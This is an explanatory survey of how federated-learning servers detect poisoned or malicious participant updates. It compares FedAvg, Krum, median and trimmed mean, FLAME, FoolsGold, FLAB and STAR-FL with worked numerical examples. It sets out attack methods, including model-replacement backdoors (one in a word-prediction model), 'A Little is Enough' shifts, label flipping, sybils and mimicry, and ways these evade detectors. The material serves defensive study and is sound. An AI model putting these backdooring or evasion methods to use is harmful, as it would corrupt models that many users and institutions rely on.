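# Detecting anomalous or malicious updates in collaborative and federated training

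## How shared training works and how a participant can corrupt it

Federated learning is a way to train one machine-learning model on data from many parties without collecting that data. Each party trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the resulting change to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. A central server combines these changes into a new shared model. Google researchers introduced the method for mobile phones in 2016, and next-word prediction on a phone keyboard remains the standard example. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also lists personalised speech recognition for Apple's Siri, models that hospitals train on their medical records, and fraud detection across banks. Collaborative training is a broader category that now includes groups of strangers who train language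 models together over the internet.

The server never sees the participants' data, so it cannot check whether an update came from honest training, a broken device or someone trying to sabotage the model. It has to find the bad updates using only the numbers they contain. This is difficult mainly because honest participants with unusual data also send unusual updates.

### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the field, divides a round into five steps. The server picks some of the available participants (a phone may qualify only while it is charging, idle and on wi-fi). It sends them the current model and a training program. Each participant runs the program on its own data and produces a slightly different model. The server collects the differences between these local models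 and the one it sent out, and combines them. Finally, it applies the combined change to the shared model. The difference a participant sends in a round is its *update*.

The usual rule for combining updates is Federated Averaging, or FedAvg, which comes from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Let $w_t$ be the shared model at the start of round $t$, $S_t$ the set of participants in that round, $n_k$ the number of training examples that participant $k$ holds, and $n$ the total over the round. If participant $k$ finishes with the local model $w^k_{t+1}$, its update is $\Delta_k = w^k_{t+1} - w_t$, and the new shared model is

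$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_k .$$

Three participants with 100, 300 and 600 examples therefore get weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. In the plain scheme, the server relies on each participant to report its own $n_k$, so a participant that overstates this number gains influence without changing its update.

### Phones and hospitals

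Researchers distinguish *cross-device* training, on phones and other gadgets, from *cross-silo* training, between a few organisations. Typical values from Avent and colleagues show how far apart the two settings are:

| | Devices | Institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in total | 1 million to 10 billion | 2 to 100 |
| Participants in one round | 50 to 5,000 | usually all of them |
| Rounds per participant | usually one at most | potentially every round |
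| Identity the server can follow | no | yes |

A detector for phones can get a good picture of an ordinary update from a round with a thousand updates, but it has few other advantages. The typical phone takes part once and carries no identifier, so the server cannot build up a record of it, and banning it afterwards achieves nothing. This turnover also hampers an attacker who owns a single phone. With 100 million phones and 1,000 rounds of 1,000 phones each, the server makes a million selections, so any given phone has about a 1 per cent chance of ever being selected. An attacker with malware on many phones is much better placed. If the attacker controls one phone in a thousand, a round of 1,000 has a 63 per cent chance ($1 - 0.999^{1000}$) of including at least one of them.

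When institutions train a model together, the server can compare a hospital's latest update with its previous twenty, but it has few other participants to compare it with. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) gives two as the smallest possible number of organisations. With two there is no majority, so when their updates disagree, the server cannot tell from the updates which one is wrong. Each participant also contributes a large share of the average in every round. Avent and colleagues note that an attacker who controls one participant may have an insignificant effect among devices but an enormous one among institutions.

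Institutions have means of control that phones lack. For *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people who work on cross-silo projects in healthcare, finance and research. They found that adoption is still limited and that establishing trust among the parties is one of the obstacles. Interviewees described legal contracts and a central coordinator as remedies. A hospital that has signed a contract is identifiable and has something to lose, so an odd update from it is probably more often a mistake than an attack.

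### What can go wrong

Some faults are accidental. A phone may drop out or report too late, which the server can register without a detector. A bug in the code that prepares the data is harder to spot. Avent and colleagues mention inverted pixels and words run together. The participant then trains correctly on the wrong input, and its update can look much like a malicious one. Cheap cameras and accidental mislabelling cause milder versions of this problem. Avent and colleagues expect accidental faults to do less damage than attacks but perhaps to be more common, so they may make up much of what a detector flags.

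Free riding is harder to detect. A free rider wants the finished model, or a reward for helping to train it, without doing the work, so it sends zeros, a little noise or a copy of something it has seen. A detector built to find large deviations will miss all of these. Some of the people Kuo and colleagues interviewed worried about fair contributions, and one answer was to require similar amounts of training data from everyone, but the server cannot count that data. Copying can also be an attack. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences, includes a "mimic" attack in which a malicious participant duplicates one honest update, giving that update more influence at the expense of the rest. Because the copy is identical to an honest update, the only suspicious sign is that the two match.

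An *untargeted* attack aims to make the shared model worse at everything. Crude attacks are easy to spot because the participant sends random noise, or computes an honest update $g$ and sends $-\lambda g$, which points in the opposite direction. Subtler attacks stay within the spread of the honest updates. In the attack called "A Little is Enough", which Zhang and colleagues also describe, the attackers estimate the mean and standard deviation of the honest values for each parameter and all shift slightly to the same side. Suppose that 10 of 50 participants are malicious. To move the median they need a majority of 26, so 16 of the 40 honest values, or 40 per cent, must lie further out than theirs. In a normal distribution, 40 per cent of values lie more than about 0.25 standard deviations above the mean. Each malicious value can therefore be that far from the honest mean, which is closer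 than most honest values are.

A *backdoor*, also called a targeted attack, changes the model's behaviour only on inputs that the attacker chooses. An image classifier might label every green car a bird and get everything else right, so the server can test it on ordinary pictures and find nothing wrong. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) calls these attacks much weaker than untargeted ones because they affect only a subset of inputs. That is fair as a measure of total damage, but backdoors tend to be harder to detect because untargeted attacks lower the model's overall accuracy.

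### Poisoned data and manipulated updates

An attacker can achieve either goal in two ways. In *data poisoning*, the attacker corrupts the training examples but leaves the training program unchanged. The simplest case is label flipping. With ten classes numbered 0 to 9, one version in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark replaces each label $l$ with $9 - l$, so every 3 becomes a 6. In *update poisoning*, or model poisoning, the attacker controls the software and can send the server any list of numbers.

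Poisoned data affects the server only through the update that training produces from it, so a defence that held against arbitrary updates would also hold against poisoned data. It is doubtful that a defence against poisoned data would hold against arbitrary updates, because a data poisoner can send only what the standard program produces from some dataset, with the standard learning rate and number of steps. Avent and colleagues conjecture that update poisoning is strictly stronger, but say they know of no formal statement of this. They also point out that many more participants may be able to poison data than updates. For example, someone who can influence what a sensor records does not need to break into the device.

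New hardware may separate the two routes in practice. Google now trains its keyboard models with a system that Daly and colleagues describe. Phones upload encrypted training data, and the server trains on it inside trusted execution environments, which are sealed parts of a processor that can prove to outsiders which code they run. Because the phones compute no model updates, a compromised phone has none to manipulate, but it could still upload false data. Intel's OpenFL, which Daly and colleagues mention as earlier work, instead places the sealed hardware with the participants. The server can then validate the code behind each update before using it, but this doesn't prevent participants from supplying false data either.

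### Why a plain average is fragile

Where participants compute their own updates, averaging doesn't limit the size of an update, so one participant can outweigh the rest by scaling its own up. Suppose ten participants have equal amounts of data, and nine honest ones send changes to a parameter that average +1. The tenth wants to move the parameter by −3. If it sends −3, the average is (9 − 3)/10 = +0.6, and the parameter still moves in the positive direction. If it multiplies its update by ten and sends −30, the average is (9 − 30)/10 = −2.1. The attacker contributes its full −3 to that average, and the honest participants contribute +0.9. Late in training, honest updates point in different directions and roughly cancel, so the same attack would bring the average close to −3.

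Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, turned this arithmetic into an attack that they named model replacement, and much of the later work on detection starts from it. Their server adds up the updates and multiplies the sum by $\eta/n$, where $n$ is here the total number of participants, including those who sit the round out, and $\eta$ is a learning rate that the server sets. The attacker trains a model $X$ that does the ordinary task well and also contains a backdoor. If $G$ is the current shared model, the attacker sends

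$$\frac{n}{\eta}\,(X - G).$$

The server's multiplication undoes the attacker's, the honest updates approximately cancel, and the new shared model is close to $X$.

The experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. The server picked ten of the 100 participants in each round, and with $\eta = 1$ the scaling factor was 100. The attacker wanted the model to classify cars as birds if they were green, had racing stripes, or stood in front of a striped wall. It trained on a mixture of these and ordinary images to preserve accuracy on the main task. After one attacker took part in one round, accuracy on the backdoor rose immediately to almost 100 per cent and then declined gradually, while accuracy on the main task did not change. The test of the backdoor was narrow, since it used 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of just three held-out pictures.

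A second experiment used a word-prediction model and posts from 83,293 Reddit users, with 100 users taking part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to complete a phrase such as "pasta from Astoria is" with the word "delicious". A single attack again worked, and even a poorly chosen backdoor lasted for more than 20 rounds. Backdoors inserted very early in training, when honest updates are large and similar to one another, soon disappeared, but later ones lasted much longer.

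Data poisoning alone failed in the single-round test and needed far more participants than model replacement when the attacker could try repeatedly. In the image task, an attacker controlling 1 per cent of participants did as well with model replacement as one controlling 20 per cent did with data poisoning. In word prediction, model replacement needed only 0.01 per cent of participants, or about eight users, to reach a mean backdoor accuracy of 50 per cent. The paper gives two different figures for how many users data poisoning would need to match this, 400 in the introduction and 2.5 per cent, or roughly 2,080, in the results. Both are at least 50 times the number needed for model replacement.

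*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) grants that model replacement can be highly effective but calls it less realistic in practice. In the attack's simplest form, the attacker must take part in a round near the end of training and know roughly what $n/\eta$ is, and a server that can inspect the update will easily spot one a hundred times too long. Bagdasaryan and colleagues partly addressed these problems. An attacker can find the factor by raising it a little each round, and smaller factors still work well. They also built an adaptive version, which trains the malicious model to look normal to a known detector. The hundredfold update is therefore best taken as a demonstration that an average puts no limit on what one participant can do, a weakness that exists whatever scaling factor the attacker uses.

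### Why honest updates differ

Such an update is hard to catch because honest updates also differ from one another, mostly because participants have different data. McMahan and colleagues call data *non-IID* when a participant's examples are not a random sample of everyone's and may represent the whole arbitrarily badly. The more general term is *heterogeneity*, which Avent and colleagues sort into five kinds. First, people write the same word with different strokes. Second, some labels hardly occur in some places, as with kangaroos outside Australia. Third, one label can cover things that look different, such as parked cars with and without snow on them. Fourth, the same input can call for different outputs, because two people may finish a sentence differently. Fifth, some participants have far more data than others.

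Real datasets probably mix all five. Most experiments, though, have imitated only the uneven spread of labels, by splitting a standard dataset unevenly by class, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues did with CIFAR-10. Such tests therefore measure a detector's error rate only on artificial variation.

Updates also differ by chance, because participants train on small random batches. The same phone with the same data would send a somewhat different update if it ran the program again. This noise shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so an average over 100 examples is about three times as noisy as one over 1,000.

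The amount of local training also varies between participants. Under FedAvg, a participant that makes $E$ passes over its $n_k$ examples in batches of size $B$ takes $E n_k / B$ steps. With five passes and batches of ten, a participant with 60 examples takes 30 steps and one with 600 takes 300, each fitting the model to its own data. The more steps participants take before averaging, the further apart their local models move, which researchers call *client drift*. An honest participant with a lot of unusual data can thus send a large update in an unusual direction, as an attacker might. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that because the purpose of federated learning is to learn from unusual data, the server should by design accept local models that are inaccurate and far from the shared one. Avent and colleagues add that a system that discards whatever is far from the median may treat its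 less typical users as noise and so serve them badly.

The server cannot settle a doubtful case by looking at the data, because the purpose of shared training is to keep the data out of its reach. Even the update may reveal too much. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a simple text model with one parameter for each word, where the non-zero entries of an update show exactly which words the user has typed. Some systems therefore use *secure aggregation*, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates, so the server cannot examine them individually.

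### Detection, robust aggregation and their errors

A server that can examine individual updates may use them in two ways. *Detection* judges whether each participant is suspect. *Robust aggregation* replaces the average with a rule that limits how far a minority can move the result, whether or not anyone identifies that minority. Suppose the nine honest changes in the earlier example were 0.6, 0.7 and so on up to 1.4, with the attacker's −30 as the tenth. Their mean is −2.1 and their median is 0.95. Using the median protects the model but doesn't identify the attacker. A detector that flagged the −30 would identify a suspect and let the server average the other nine changes, which gives exactly 1.0.

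Robust aggregation reduces accuracy even when nobody attacks, because it limits the influence of unusual updates from honest participants as well as malicious ones. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained their word-prediction model with a median-based rule and no attacker present, its accuracy was 16.2 per cent instead of 19.3. Detection avoids this loss only to the extent that it correctly distinguishes malicious updates from honest ones.

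In practice the two overlap. Khan and colleagues sort defences by whether they filter updates, re-weight them or modify them. Their filtering category includes both FLDetector, which identifies malicious participants and removes them from training, and the trimmed mean, which drops the extreme values of each parameter separately without identifying anyone. A useful distinction is whether a method produces a list of suspects at the end of a round, because someone can then investigate them, exclude them or find out that they were innocent.

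Three measures describe how good a detector's list of flagged participants is. The *false positive rate* is the share of honest updates that the detector flags. *Recall* is the share of malicious participants that it flags, and *precision* is the share of flagged participants who are malicious. Precision can be low even when recall is high and the false positive rate is low. In a round of 1,000 phones, 20 of them malicious, a detector with a recall of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 5 per cent flags 18 of the 20 malicious phones and 49 of the 980 honest ones. Its precision is therefore 18/67, or 27 per cent.

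If the server only leaves those phones out of one round, it does little harm. The same false positive rate is a much bigger problem when ten hospitals train together for 100 rounds. If nine of them are honest, they send 900 updates, and about 45 are falsely flagged. If the false alarms fell at random, an honest hospital would have a chance of $0.95^{100}$, about 0.6 per cent, of getting through training without one. They are unlikely to fall at random, because a hospital with unusual patients has them in every round, so most of the false alarms would fall on that hospital.

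## Scoring an update against those of the other participants

A server can compare the updates it receives in the same round even if it has no data of its own and no record of past rounds. This works from the first round, including for phones that take part only once. The comparison depends on an assumption about the group, usually that most members are honest, and on which property of the updates is measured.

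### Five measures of an update

Suppose a model has only two parameters and five participants send updates. Four are honest. A sends (1.0, 0.2), B sends (0.9, 0.1), C sends (1.1, 0.3) and D sends (0.8, 0.2). The fifth, E, is hostile and sends (−3.0, −0.6), which is A's update multiplied by −3. The honest updates average (0.95, 0.20), but the mean of all five is (0.16, 0.04), so E has cancelled most of the round's progress and made the mean a poor reference for scoring updates. The coordinate-wise median, which takes the middle value of each parameter separately, is (0.9, 0.2), still close to the honest average.

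A more careful attacker might send E′ = (0.8, −0.2) instead. This goes along with the honest updates on the first parameter and pushes the second gently the other way. With E′ in E's place the median is still (0.9, 0.2), so one table can hold the scores for both cases:

| Update | Length | Cosine to median | Distance from median | Flipped signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1.0, 0.2) | 1.02 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0 of 2 |
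| B (0.9, 0.1) | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0 of 2 |
| C (1.1, 0.3) | 1.14 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0 of 2 |
| D (0.8, 0.2) | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0 of 2 |
| E (−3.0, −0.6) | 3.06 | −1.00 | 3.98 | 2 of 2 |
| E′ (0.8, −0.2) | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.41 | 1 of 2 |

The *length* of an update, or its norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared values. E can be detected by its length, but length doesn't measure direction, so it can't distinguish E′ from D, which is equally long.

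*Cosine similarity* compares only the directions of two updates. For updates $u$ and $v$ it is $u \cdot v / (\|u\|\,\|v\|)$, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. E scores almost exactly −1. An attacker who sent A's update multiplied by 100 would score 1 against A.

*Distance* combines the two, since

$$\|u - v\|^2 = \|u\|^2 + \|v\|^2 - 2\,\|u\|\,\|v\|\cos\theta ,$$

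where $\theta$ is the angle between the updates. It catches updates that are too long as well as long ones that point the wrong way. It is weak against short updates, which stay fairly close to everything whatever their direction.

The share of *flipped signs* is the fraction of parameters that an update moves in the opposite direction from the majority, regardless of how far. It helps detect an attacker who reverses many small values, but misses one who only exaggerates the size of the changes. SignGuard, a defence in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, therefore uses signs together with length. It first drops updates much longer or shorter than the median, then clusters the rest by their sign counts on a random sample of parameters and keeps the largest cluster. Late in training, when honest updates roughly cancel out, their signs are close to random and the measure is of little use.

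The last measure is an update's position along the *main directions of variation*. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the updates differ most, then the next, and so on. With E in the group, the first direction is almost exactly the line from the honest updates to E. Along it, E lies 3.22 from the mean and the next farthest update, C, lies 0.97 away. With E′ instead, the two distances are 0.34 and 0.25. A defence called DnC, which Zhang and colleagues also tested, computes such scores on a random subset of parameters and discards the most extreme updates. It works well against attackers who all push the same way, because their common push becomes a direction of variation. But in an honest group, the largest difference may come from the language members type in, and then speakers of the rarer language get the extreme scores.

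E′ is not far outside the honest group on any of the five scores. A server that flagged lengths above 2, cosines below 0.5 or distances above 1 would catch E but miss E′. E′ still does harm, because it changes the average to (0.92, 0.12), so the second parameter moves only 60 per cent as far as it would with honest updates only. Here, a distance limit of 0.3 would catch E′ without flagging any honest update, since the farthest of those is only 0.22 from the median. Real honest updates are seldom so close together, and choosing the limit is a separate problem.

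Combining measures doesn't necessarily improve detection. Palit (2025), in *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks*, scored updates by direction, length and effect on accuracy on a small validation set. Ten participants trained on CIFAR-10, five in each round. Palit reports a ROC-AUC between 0.51 and 0.57 for the detector across four ways of acting on the scores. ROC-AUC is the chance that a malicious participant gets a more suspicious score than an honest one, so guessing would give 0.5.

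### Krum

The first method backed by a proof used distances between updates. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) wanted a rule for combining updates that would tolerate *Byzantine* participants, meaning those who behave arbitrarily. They showed that no weighted average can do so, even against one attacker. Two colluding attackers can defeat the obvious alternative, which is to choose the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others.

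For example, suppose eight honest participants all send 1 for a single parameter. One colluder sends −89, which is too far from the other values to be picked. The other sends −9, the mean of all ten values. The total squared distance from −9 to the other values is 8 × 10² + 80² = 7,200, while the total for each honest value is 90² + 10² = 8,200. The server picks −9 because it has the smallest total.

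Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues propose, prevents this by ignoring whatever is far away. With $n$ participants, of whom at most $f$ are malicious, the server

1. computes the squared distance between every pair of updates,
2. gives each update a score, the sum of its squared distances to its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours, and
3. uses the update with the lowest score as the result of the round.

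In the ten-person case $f = 2$, so only six neighbours count. The honest values score 0 and the −9 scores 600. In the five-update example $f = 1$, so two neighbours count. A and B tie at 0.04, D scores 0.06, C 0.10 and E 30.78. The server breaks the tie in favour of the participant that comes first on its list, so it applies A's update. With E′ the server makes the same choice, but E′ scores only 0.26.

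The proof requires $2f + 2 < n$. Of an update's $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours, at most $f$ are malicious, so at least $n - 2f - 2$ are honest. If that number is positive, a malicious update can be selected only if it is close to honest ones. With 50 participants, Krum tolerates 23 attackers, even if they collude and see every honest update before sending their own. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh put the limit for Multi-Krum, a version that averages several low-scoring updates, at 33 per cent, which is stricter than this condition.

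Even the original condition may be too strict for a handful of hospitals. With one attacker among four participants, $2f + 2$ equals $n$, and Krum has no guarantee. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) analyses a slightly changed version that uses $n - f - 1$ neighbours, and proves a guarantee for any $f$ below $n/2$, which covers this case.

Krum's proof also assumes that honest updates are independent draws from a single distribution, which isn't true in federated learning when participants' data differ. Krum then selects the update from the participant whose data are most typical and discards what the others could contribute in that round. Multi-Krum loses less information, but it still leaves some updates out of every round. If the server treats those updates as suspect, it will flag the honest participants least like the rest even when there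 is no attacker.

### Median and trimmed mean

The coordinate-wise median requires an honest majority but no estimate of $f$. The trimmed mean sorts the values of each parameter, drops a share $\beta$ from each end and averages the rest, so $\beta$ must be at least as large as the malicious share. In the example, $\beta = 0.2$ removes one value from each end. The result, (0.9, 0.17), is the same for E and E′ because the median and trimmed mean both exclude values by rank, regardless of how extreme they are.

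Both rules take collusion into account. While honest participants are the majority, the median of each parameter stays within the range of the honest values, whatever the others send. Colluders can still push it towards one end of that range, as in the "A Little is Enough" attack. The trimmed mean can also exclude an honest participant. It removes C's value as the highest in both parameters, so C contributes nothing to the round, even though it only learned a little more than the others.

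*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) works out how accurate the two rules are. If $m$ participants hold $n$ examples each and a share $\alpha$ of them is malicious, the error of the trimmed mean is, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}} .$$

The median adds a $1/n$ term but needs weaker assumptions. With 100 participants, 600 examples each and 10 per cent of participants malicious, both terms of the formula are about 0.004. With 10,000 participants, the second term is ten times smaller and the first is unchanged. Adding participants while the share of attackers stays the same therefore reduces the error from honest noise but not the error from the attack.

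### Why distances blur in large models

The two-parameter example makes all of these methods look more effective than they are in large models. Suppose a model has a million parameters, and each honest update is a common signal plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 in every parameter. The squared distance between two honest updates is then about 2 × 1,000,000 × 0.001² = 2. For $d$ parameters, this distance varies from pair to pair by a fraction $\sqrt{2/d}$, which is 0.14 per cent here. If an attacker shifts ten parameters by 0.01, or ten standard deviations each, the squared distance from every other update grows by 10 × 0.01² = 0.001. That is an increase of only 0.05 per cent, too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation. Honest updates vary far more than this when participants have different data.

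Cosine similarity also distinguishes updates less clearly when noise outweighs the signal they share. If the common signal has a length of 0.1 and the noise a length of 1, two honest updates have a cosine of about 0.01, which makes them nearly perpendicular.

Krum's guarantee contains the same difficulty. Besides the limit on $f$, it requires

$$\eta(n,f)\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma < \|g\| ,$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise in each parameter, $g$ is the true gradient and $\eta$ is a factor that grows with the number of participants and attackers. For 50 participants and 10 attackers, the formula of Blanchard and colleagues gives $\eta \approx 19.6$, so the noise in an honest update may be at most about 5 per cent as long as the gradient. If the two are equally long, each participant needs batches almost 400 times as large, since noise falls only with the square root of the batch size. Krum may still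 work when the condition fails, but then the proof no longer says so.

The median's small errors in each parameter add up. An error of one unit in each of a million parameters makes an error vector 1,000 units long. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) shows that, assuming only bounded covariance, the worst-case error of the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean exceeds the best achievable by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) acknowledges this weakness but notes that both rules are simple, fast and still good in low dimensions.

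The server may detect a small attack more easily if it scores fewer dimensions. If an attacker changes ten parameters, all in a last layer of 5,000, and the server scores only that layer, the expected squared distance between honest updates is 0.01 and varies by 2 per cent. The attack adds 10 per cent to that distance, so it stands out. Projecting the updates onto a few main directions serves the same purpose. With either method, the server can miss an attack that lies outside the chosen layer or directions.

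### FLAME

Another response is to group whole updates by direction. *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) divides backdoored models into those that point in an unusual direction, those that are unusually long, and those that are neither, and its defence has a step for each.

In FLAME, the server first computes the cosine distance (one minus the cosine) between every pair of submitted models and clusters them with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups without needing the number of groups in advance. It keeps only the models in a cluster that contains more than half of the participants. It then shortens any remaining update longer than the median length. Finally, it adds random noise to the new shared model to weaken any remaining backdoor.

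The number of clusters is left open because an attacker can exploit a defence that always forms two. If the attacker plants two different backdoors at once, the updates carrying one of them may end up in the same cluster as the honest updates.

In the example, the first step discards E. It would probably discard E′ too, because the cosine distance between E′ and any honest update is at least 0.06, while no two honest updates are more than 0.012 apart. The second step cuts C from 1.14 to 1.02. Nguyen and colleagues assume that attackers make up less than half of the group, but allow them to collude and to know exactly how the defence works. They don't claim to find every malicious update. They use clustering to remove the most damaging ones, so that less noise is enough to counter the rest.

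Nguyen and colleagues report that FLAME removes backdoors in image classification, word prediction and intrusion detection with negligible loss of accuracy. Later tests by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FLAB*, were less favourable. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a backdoor succeeded against FLAME 2 per cent of the time when 10 per cent of the round's participants were malicious, 15 per cent when 30 per cent were, and 86 per cent when half were. FLAME assumes that fewer than half are malicious, so the last case falls outside its assumptions. But on CIFAR-10, the backdoor succeeded 39 per cent of the time with only two attackers among 20 participants, slightly more often than against a plain average. Wang and colleagues were testing FLAME as a rival to their own method, which is a reason for some caution.

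### FoolsGold and excessive similarity

Any method that trusts the largest group fails once an attacker can create fake participants, known as *sybils*, at will. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, showed that two sybils can be enough. Ten honest participants, each holding pictures of only one digit, trained a digit classifier alongside sybils holding pictures of 1s labelled as 7s. The finished model read 36 per cent of 1s as 7s with one sybil, and 96 per cent with two. The two sybils outnumbered the only honest participant that had correctly labelled 1s.

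Fung and colleagues' defence, FoolsGold, reverses the usual reasoning. Honest participants have different data and should send different updates, whereas sybils pursue one goal and should send similar ones. Excessive similarity is therefore the warning sign. The server

1. adds up each participant's updates over the rounds so far, because one small batch is too noisy to judge by,
2. computes the cosine similarity between every pair of totals, with an emphasis on the parameters that matter most to the model's output,
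3. lowers the weight of participants that closely resemble someone else, after a "pardoning" step that protects honest participants who resemble a sybil by chance, and
4. rescales the weights so that the highest equals 1.

Lengths play no part, since an attacker can change the length of an update freely but can't change its direction without weakening the attack.

FoolsGold sets no limit on the number of attackers, and its design does not rely on an honest majority, although Zhang and colleagues list it among the methods that need one. It does need every class to appear in the data of at least one honest participant. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) points out that the rescaling also assumes at least one participant is honest. The method works only against colluders who act alike, so a lone attacker whose updates resemble no one else's keeps its full weight.

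A simplified version of FoolsGold's rule, in which each participant's weight is one minus its highest cosine with any other participant, does badly on the five-update example. The four honest updates, A to D, all have cosines of at least 0.98 with one another, so E gets by far the largest weight. After rescaling, each honest update has less than half a per cent of the total weight. FLAME uses the same cosines but accepts A to D as the majority and discards E. FoolsGold was designed for varied data and many sybils, and the example has neither.

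The two methods also harm different honest participants. FLAME would tend to exclude those with rare data, such as the only phone in a round whose owner types in Welsh. If 60 per cent of hospitals treat adults and 40 per cent treat children, it could exclude every children's hospital. FoolsGold would penalise honest participants with nearly the same data, such as two clinics that share patients. It is also open to the "mimic" attack, in which an attacker copies an honest participant, because it penalises the original as well as the copy. Choosing between the two methods would require knowing how much honest data vary, but the server has no access to the data.

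### Scoring only the last layer

Several recent designs apply these ideas to the last layer of an image classifier, which turns the features from earlier layers into a label. In ResNet-18, a common model with about 11 million parameters, that layer has 5,130 parameters for ten classes.

FLAB, the method of Wang and colleagues, uses only ten of the model's parameters, the *biases*, which are constants that the model adds to the score of each class. For the usual classification loss, the gradient of a bias equals the average probability that the model gives to the class minus the share of the batch that carries its label. Suppose an untrained model gives each class a probability of 0.1. An attacker relabels 40 per cent of its pictures as 3s, and the other 60 per cent are spread evenly over the ten digits. Label 3 then makes up 46 per cent of the batch, so its bias gradient is 0.10 − 0.46 =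 −0.36. For every other digit, the gradient is 0.10 − 0.06 = +0.04. The gap of 0.40 equals the poisoned share, and the label with the lowest gradient is the attacker's target.

The server computes this gap for every update and sorts the gaps into a high and a low group. In the high group, it finds the most common label and removes the updates that point to it. FLAB needs no honest majority, but it relies on all attackers colluding on one target label. If they split among several labels, it would remove only the largest faction in a round.

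Wang and colleagues simulated 100 participants, with 20 per round, and included every attacker in each round. On MNIST, with 18 of the 20 malicious, the backdoor succeeded 0.7 per cent of the time under their method, compared with 92 per cent under FLAME. On CIFAR-10, with 16 of the 20 malicious, it succeeded 4 per cent of the time, but the model's best accuracy was 63 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for plain averaging. The results depended heavily on which parameters the server scored. In an MNIST test with 10 per cent of the attackers' pictures poisoned, the backdoor succeeded 0.65 per cent of the time when the server scored a layer's biases and 66 per cent when it scored the layer's other weights.

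An honest participant whose pictures are 46 per cent 3s would produce the same gradient as the attacker. Wang and colleagues accept that FLAB removes such participants and argue that losing unbalanced data does little harm to the model, though it may do more harm to the participants. FLAB also failed when the attack concentrated on one class, for example by relabelling only 7s as 3s, because the label shares then provided too little evidence of the attack.

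Tabassum and Wu (2026), in *STAR-FL*, reduce the last-layer updates to their two main directions, split them into two clusters and suspect the cluster whose members are more alike, as FoolsGold would. They add a check of each participant against its own past, and a robust aggregation step that reverses the change to any parameter on which the signs of the updates disagree too much. Their simulation had 20 participants, ten per round, and 30 per cent of them were malicious. Each entry below gives the backdoor's success rate followed by ordinary accuracy, in per cent:

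| Method | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 100 / 92.3 | 77.5 / 78.1 | 52 / 59.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 99.5 / 92.3 | 68.9 / 77.0 | 44 / 57.9 |
| Median | 77.4 / 91.3 | 66.0 / 72.4 | 34 / 42.8 |
| FoolsGold | 39.5 / 91.9 | 71.3 / 75.0 | 43 / 57.8 |
| STAR-FL | 3.6 / 90.0 | 4.1 / 72.6 | 7 / 53.6 |

How much the detector contributes is less clear. In a further test with 10 per cent of participants malicious, Tabassum and Wu switched off parts of the system. On CIFAR-10, robust aggregation alone held the backdoor's success rate to 4.7 per cent with an accuracy of 75.3 per cent, and clustering alone held it to 4.6 per cent with an accuracy of 78.2 per cent. The complete system held it to 3.2 per cent with an accuracy of 74.6 per cent. On Fashion-MNIST, robust aggregation alone did better against the backdoor than the complete system (1.3 per cent against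 2.3 per cent). At that level of attack, either part alone provides most of the protection, and clustering reduces accuracy less.

In the Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 columns, every participant also drew its data from the same mixture. When Tabassum and Wu made the label shares uneven across participants, with 30 per cent of participants malicious, the backdoor's success rate on Fashion-MNIST rose to 20 per cent. Accuracy fell to 79 per cent on Fashion-MNIST and 43 per cent on CIFAR-10.

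FLAB and the clustering step of STAR-FL both split the participants into two groups in every round and search one group for attackers, even when there is no attack. With no attacker present, FLAB lowered accuracy by 0.5 percentage points on MNIST and 1.1 on CIFAR-10. These losses are small, but neither paper reports a false positive rate, so the number of honest participants each method excluded is unknown.

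*FedDLAD* (Ding, Yang and Huang, 2025) is designed to repair such mistakes. The server first separates trusted from untrusted participants by cosine distance. In both groups, it then reverses the sign of any value that lies too far outside the middle half of the values for that parameter. Finally, it readmits the untrusted updates whose corrected direction best matches the trusted average. With a common setting for "too far" (one and a half times the width of the middle half), the correction turns E′ into (0.8, 0.2), the same as D, and E into (3.0, 0.6), which now points the right way. If the first step had put E among the untrusted, the server would readmit it at three times the normal length, and the round would overshoot the honest average by about 40 per cent.

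## Scoring an update against a model trained on trusted data

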